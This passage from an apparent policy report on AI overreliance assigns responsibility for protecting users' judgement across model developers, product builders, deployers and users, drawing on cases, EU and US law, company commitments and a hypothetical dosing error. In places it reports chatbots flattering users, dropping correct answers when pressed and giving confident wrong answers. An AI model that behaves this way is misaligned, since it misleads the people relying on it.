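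The stepped design needs many participants, because only a few start or stop at any one time. When constant access made people 10 points more likely to follow the AI, the design needed more than about 830 participants to estimate the overall effect better than randomising each decision did. With a 20-point change, about 175 were enough. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the AI gives a single recommendation, which isn't true of chatbots, and that colleagues don't influence each other, which isn't true in many workplaces.

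Penda's 2025 study shows why it can be worth withdrawing a tool from some users. The share of visits in which the AI's first rating of at least one section was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who saw the alerts, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those who didn't. Korom and colleagues suggest that the tool was training clinicians to avoid common mistakes. The clinicians may also have learned to write notes that GPT-4o was less likely to flag. To find out whether they had become better at working without the alerts, Penda would have had to switch the alerts off for some of them and have physicians examine the same patients.

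## Who should be responsible for protecting users' judgement?

Each party should be responsible for the part it controls and should have to show that its part works. This is hard to apply because a wrong answer usually involves several parties. At Penda Health, OpenAI trained the model, Penda built the traffic-light tool and ran the clinics, and clinicians decided what to do about each alert.

### Who controls what

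| Party | What it controls | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and so the model's knowledge, hedges and flattery | The task, the stakes and who is asking |
| Product builder | The system prompt, sources, layout, warnings and automatic checks | How busy or experienced its customers' staff are |
| Deployer | Who uses the product, their training and workload, and any second check | How the developer trained the model |
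| User | Whether to ask, check, accept or report an answer | Errors that look like right answers |

A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital, that uses an AI product in its own work. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both training models and building ChatGPT. Someone who uses ChatGPT at home has no deployer.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For overreliance, that party depends on the error. It is the developer if the fix is to stop a model from abandoning a right answer when a user objects, and the airline if the fix is to replace an outdated baggage policy.

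### Developers reach every product

A developer can correct a fault in a model once and protect the users of every product that runs on it. The developer also has test results that nobody else has, such as how often the model guesses when it should decline to answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that many organisations may buy the same AI system, so one weakness can cause failures in all of them. A hospital that buys the system can't repair the weakness and may discover it only after a patient has been harmed.

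A model won't always have the user's context. A question about the gap between two doses could come from a pharmacist, a parent or a novelist. Giving a hint instead of the answer would help a nursing student but hinder a nurse on a night shift. Any default the developer chooses will be wrong for some users, and a product builder may change it in the system prompt.

This objection limits developers' responsibilities, but many remain. A developer can train a model to express uncertainty accurately and to change its answer when given good evidence, but not when a user merely insists. Both behaviours help the pharmacist, the parent and the novelist, so the developer doesn't need to know who is asking. The developer can also tell product builders what the model does badly and warn them before an update changes its behaviour. The builder is better placed to choose between hints and full answers,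 because that choice depends on the user's purpose.

### Builders and deployers know the task

An airline that deploys a chatbot knows that baggage questions have definite answers, where the rules are written down, and what happens if a passenger gets one wrong. It can have the chatbot quote the rule or pass the question to a person. Deployers also control things that developers can't change, such as how many cases an employee must finish in an hour.

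A Canadian case shows why this knowledge should bring responsibility. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy, and the airline argued that Moffatt could have read it there. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

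Builders who are given a duty to protect users' judgement may meet it with a token warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a considerable risk that companies will treat the EU's rule on automation bias as a duty to notify people that the bias exists. A company can easily add a notice and prove that it displayed one, but explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot did not reliably change what people believed. A duty to achieve a result, such as lower wrong-answer acceptance (*a*) without a large fall in right-answer acceptance (*c*), would be much harder to meet with a notice.

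Laux and Ruschemeier note that a duty that addresses only overreliance could encourage companies to design systems whose advice users reject too often. The company that sells the system would look careful, but the deployer and the people affected by its decisions would be worse off when staff rejected good advice.

### How much should users have to check?

The case for leaving responsibility with users starts from their right to run their own affairs. A traveller asking about a power bank knows what it cost and how long is left before the flight. Someone asking for a film recommendation may reasonably accept a poor one. A product that forces both through the same questions treats them as less capable than they are and takes up their time without their permission.

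Professionals have taken on a stronger duty to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a US court fined two New York lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, then stood by the cases when the court questioned them. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and their profession already required them to. Moffatt, by contrast, was a customer asking the company's chatbot about the company's own policy. The two outcomes are consistent if responsibility depends on what a person had the means and the duty to check.

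Users can't check for errors they don't suspect, and someone who feels understood by a chatbot may not recognise when it is flattering them. Ibrahim and colleagues expect educating users to bring diminishing returns when a system's design encourages overreliance.

The argument from autonomy is also weaker when someone else bears the loss. Suppose checking a dose takes a nurse a minute, worth $1, and the assistant is wrong once in 1,000 answers. If an error would cause the nurse $200 worth of trouble, the nurse's expected loss from not checking is 20 cents, less than the cost of the check. If the same error would do $50,000 of harm to the patient, the patient's expected loss is $50. Most nurses care about their patients as well as themselves, but a hospital shouldn't depend on that when it can give nurses time to check.

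### The dispute over paternalism

Interfering with people for their own good is paternalism, and philosophers have long disagreed about when it is justified. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that an officer may pull back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the officer should warn the person and let them decide.

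A chatbot's answer is like Mill's risky bridge, so his reasoning seems to favour warnings over forced pauses. That reasoning holds only if a warning informs the person's choice, however, and a standing disclaimer under every reply hardly does. A builder who agrees with Mill therefore has to provide a warning specific enough to act on.

Defenders of intervention add that no design is neutral. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein make this argument about choices in general in *Nudge* (2008). Every product has a default tone, presents information in some order and requires some effort to get from an answer to its source. If these defaults influence users anyway, a company may as well choose ones that help them.

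Critics can accept this and still distrust the company that makes the design choices. A company that knows which designs slow people down could also use that knowledge to keep them talking to the AI. It may also misjudge what is good for users, for instance by forcing them to pause before every answer.

Making some protections easier for users to decline than others would resolve much of the disagreement. Training a model to be accurate and to report its uncertainty honestly takes no choice away from users. Pauses and hints do limit choice, so adults should be able to switch them off in their own affairs, preferably with a visible setting. A hospital may still require its staff to make a second check, because the patient has not agreed to skip it. The hardest cases are people who knowingly choose a flattering chatbot. Respecting their choice of tone seems right, but it doesn't oblige a developer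 to let the model tell them false things.

### Blame can fall on the person with the least control

Organisations often respond to the risk of AI errors by requiring a person to approve each decision. That person then takes the blame if something goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation.

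One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the filters that set off the accident.

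Another example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking down, and within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that Volvo's built-in emergency braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

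Elish objects to treating these operators' mistakes as the whole explanation, but does not deny that they made mistakes. Blame does not always fall on the operator. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators had no way of seeing the fault, and months of inquiry had already traced it to the manufacturer. A chatbot's users are easier to blame than those operators because in theory they could nearly always have checked its answers, even if their employer gave them no time to do so.

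*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the errors, and they shift responsibility to front-line staff. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as US policymakers' increasingly common default safeguard.

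Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works, and the public would then review its case. This is a better test than asking whether a person signs off on each decision, but the standard should be whether people and the algorithm together do better than the agency's current practice. Clinicians at Penda made many treatment errors without AI, so a rule that blocked every imperfect tool could leave patients with worse care.

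### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act appears to be the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, according to Laux and Ruschemeier. Its main duties on overreliance apply only to high-risk systems. These include many systems used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices, but not ordinary travel chatbots. The European Commission has estimated that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

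The Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it at work. The provider is usually what this report calls the product builder.

- Article 13 requires the provider to make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", in the text that the website RGPD reproduces as *Article 13*.
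- Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording on automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the system's output, and they must be able to override it or stop it.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer's duties also include monitoring the system, keeping its logs for at least six months and reporting serious incidents.

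None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the standards that explain how to comply were late. An amending law published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, as the law firm Cooley explains.

Some weaker duties already apply. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give product builders documentation on what their models can and can't do. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. The July amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also softened a duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so providers and deployers now need only take measures to support their staff's AI literacy.

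Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the EU AI Act assigns responsibility for automation bias too narrowly. Only Article 14, which sets requirements for providers, mentions the bias, yet deployers control many of its causes, including fatigue, workload and training. They think courts could read Article 26 as giving deployers a matching duty. They also argue that providers should have to show that their measures against the bias work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

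Enforcement will be difficult even on that reading. A regulator that wants to fine a company would need evidence of automation bias, and one bad decision is very weak evidence, since an attentive person might have made it too. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the oversight worked, for instance by checking time stamps for approvals that came too fast. In some work, people also disagree about the right answer. If a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. A provider that had set its own fairness limit at 80% would treat this as a warning sign, but the employer might still judge the selection fair, and a court would apply discrimination law instead of the provider's limit.

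Ibrahim and colleagues likewise argue that regulation in general can't work without precise measures of when and where overreliance occurs. The audits and trials that companies could run for their own purposes would also give regulators the evidence they lack.

Another EU law may give companies a stronger reason to keep such evidence. The new Product Liability Directive covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. If an injured person makes a plausible claim, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

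### What US federal and state rules require

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some clinical decision software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
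2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient or about medicine in general.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition directly addresses overreliance. Software for emergencies will have difficulty meeting it because users have no time to review the recommendations. The 2026 revision is more permissive in another respect. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends just that option, as long as it meets the other conditions.

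The weakness of the fourth condition is that professionals who can review the evidence may not review it well. A product could satisfy the condition and still mislead its users, as the cited passages in the dermatology experiment sometimes did. Evidence of how professionals perform when the software is wrong would be a better test.

California and New York have focused on companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a child, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. Both laws require operators to have a plan for users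 who express suicidal thoughts, and both exclude ordinary customer-service bots.

These notices may prevent some people from mistaking a chatbot for a person, but they don't help anyone find a wrong answer. A similar banner had no clear effect on how people judged a flattering chatbot. S934, a New York bill introduced in 2025, is more relevant because it proposes a notice that a generative AI system's output may be inaccurate, but the notice would be the same on every answer.

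Another California law, AB 3030, reflects legislators' trust in human review. Since January 2025, it has required health facilities to put a disclaimer on clinical messages that generative AI writes to patients, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. Whether that review protects patients depends on how carefully the professional reads, which the law doesn't measure.

### What companies have committed to

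OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document that describes how their models should behave. Microsoft has published advice for people who build products around models.

OpenAI's Model Spec includes a rule against sycophancy, under which the facts in an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The spec also ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the model.

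The ranking is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many right answers a model should withhold to avoid one confident error. A developer could follow it with a model that almost never declines to answer or with one that constantly does. A stated threshold, such as the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose, would therefore be a firmer commitment.

Anthropic addresses independent thinking more directly in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Under it, Claude should protect users' ability to reason for themselves, which includes "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude". Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, but Claude should help someone learn if they have said they want to improve.

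This standard is better than simply discouraging reliance because it leaves room for sensible delegation, but it is hard to apply. Claude may have only one message from which to infer what a person would endorse, and the person may not know either.

Written commitments don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy, two months before the company released the flattering GPT-4o update. The rule did make the failure easier to identify, since anyone could compare the model with OpenAI's own standard. Anthropic has gone further by publishing rates of sycophancy for Claude, although it measured them itself. Both companies let product builders adjust their models within limits, so users may not get the behaviour the companies tested.

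Microsoft's advice covers what those two documents leave to others. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind the company's Overreliance Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework. Under the framework, product teams should give users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signal when they should verify an answer, and make verification easy. Microsoft also tells teams to test these measures with users, which makes its advice the most practical of the three, but it does not oblige other companies to run the tests or publish bad results.

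### A wrong dose with a plausible citation

A junior doctor is treating an 80 kg patient who has a blood clot and severe kidney disease. The doctor asks the hospital's AI assistant for the dose of enoxaparin, a blood thinner. It answers "80 mg every 12 hours" and links to the hospital's guideline. The link works, and the passage gives that dose for an 80 kg patient.

But the passage is about patients whose kidneys work. For severe kidney impairment, the US label recommends 80 mg once a day at this weight, half the usual daily amount, because the drug builds up and can cause dangerous bleeding. The citation is real and relevant, and the dose is right for most patients, so a hurried doctor could open the link and feel reassured.

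Each party could have done something about this error, and each could produce evidence about its own part:

| Party | What it should do | What it should have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ask about kidney function or state what it has assumed | How often the model gets doses wrong, and how often its citations fail to support them |
| Product builder | Show the patient's kidney result beside the dose, and block doses that conflict with it | How many wrong and right doses clinicians accept with this interface |
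| Hospital | Keep guidelines current, allow time for checks and have a pharmacist review high-risk drugs | What regular audits and safe drills find in its own wards |
| Doctor | Make the checks that the hospital has allowed time for, and report errors | That they made those checks |

The developer should provide its evidence with the model, and the builder should provide its own with the product. A randomised comparison of interfaces that use the same model would show what the builder's design adds. The hospital should not have to repeat that work, but it must check whether the results hold for its own patients and staff.

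Proving that each part works separately is not enough, because the parts can still fail in combination. Elish describes a similar gap in aviation. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. No certificate covered how the pilots and the automation on Air France Flight 447 worked together. When the plane lost its speed readings over the Atlantic in 2009, the autopilot disconnected as designed, but the pilots misread the situation and all 228 people on board died.

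Some invented figures show how this could happen in the hospital. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions about doses, and 20 of its answers are wrong but have a plausible citation. The product's automatic check blocks 12 of these. Doctors catch 2 of the remaining 8, and a pharmacist catches half of the other 6, so 3 wrong doses reach patients. Now suppose the doctors stop checking because a pharmacist will review the order, and the pharmacist reviews it less carefully because the software has already checked it. If the doctors catch none of the 8 and the pharmacist catches only a quarter, 6 wrong doses reach patients, twice as many as before, although the model and the automatic check still work as their makers promised.

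Someone therefore has to test the whole arrangement. Before launch, the builder is the natural choice, working with a few hospitals, because it can change the interface and choose the model. After launch, the hospital should take over, because only it can see the orders, staffing and outcomes. The developer should keep the tested version of the model available or give enough notice for a replacement to be tested.

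If the patient is harmed, responsibility should depend on what an investigation finds:

| Finding | Who should mainly answer for it |
|---|---|
| The kidney result was in the patient's record, but the product never gave it to the model | Product builder |
| The model had the result and ignored it, far more often than the developer had disclosed | Model developer |
| The developer had disclosed this weakness, but the builder sold the assistant for dosing without a safeguard | Product builder |
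| The hospital's guideline left out kidney disease, or managers had cancelled the pharmacist's review to save time | Hospital |
| The screen showed a clear conflict, and the doctor had time to read it but dismissed it | Doctor, and the hospital too if other staff routinely dismiss the same alert |

In the last case, the hospital's records of how often other doctors dismiss the same alert matter a great deal. If 90% of doctors dismiss it, the problem is probably the alert or the workload, and punishing one doctor would create the crumple zone that Elish describes. The doctor has more to explain if hardly anyone else dismisses it.

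A party that can't produce evidence about its own role should not get the benefit of the doubt. Otherwise, parties would have an incentive to measure nothing, and the blame would fall on whoever kept the best records. This rule would apply a presumption like the one in the EU's liability directive to hospitals as well as manufacturers.

A small clinic can't afford to run a trial with hundreds of clinicians, and strict demands for proof might keep a useful assistant from the patients who most need it. Several clinics could share one test if their staff and patients are similar, and a clinic could begin with uses where an error does little harm, such as drafting appointment letters. For doses of drugs such as enoxaparin, it could keep having a pharmacist check them until the evidence is available.

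The patient should not have to wait while four parties argue about their shares of the responsibility. The hospital chose the assistant and owes the patient safe care, so it could pay compensation first, then recover the money from the builder or the developer if they were at fault. For that to work, the hospital's contracts must not let those companies escape liability with a clause telling users to verify every answer.
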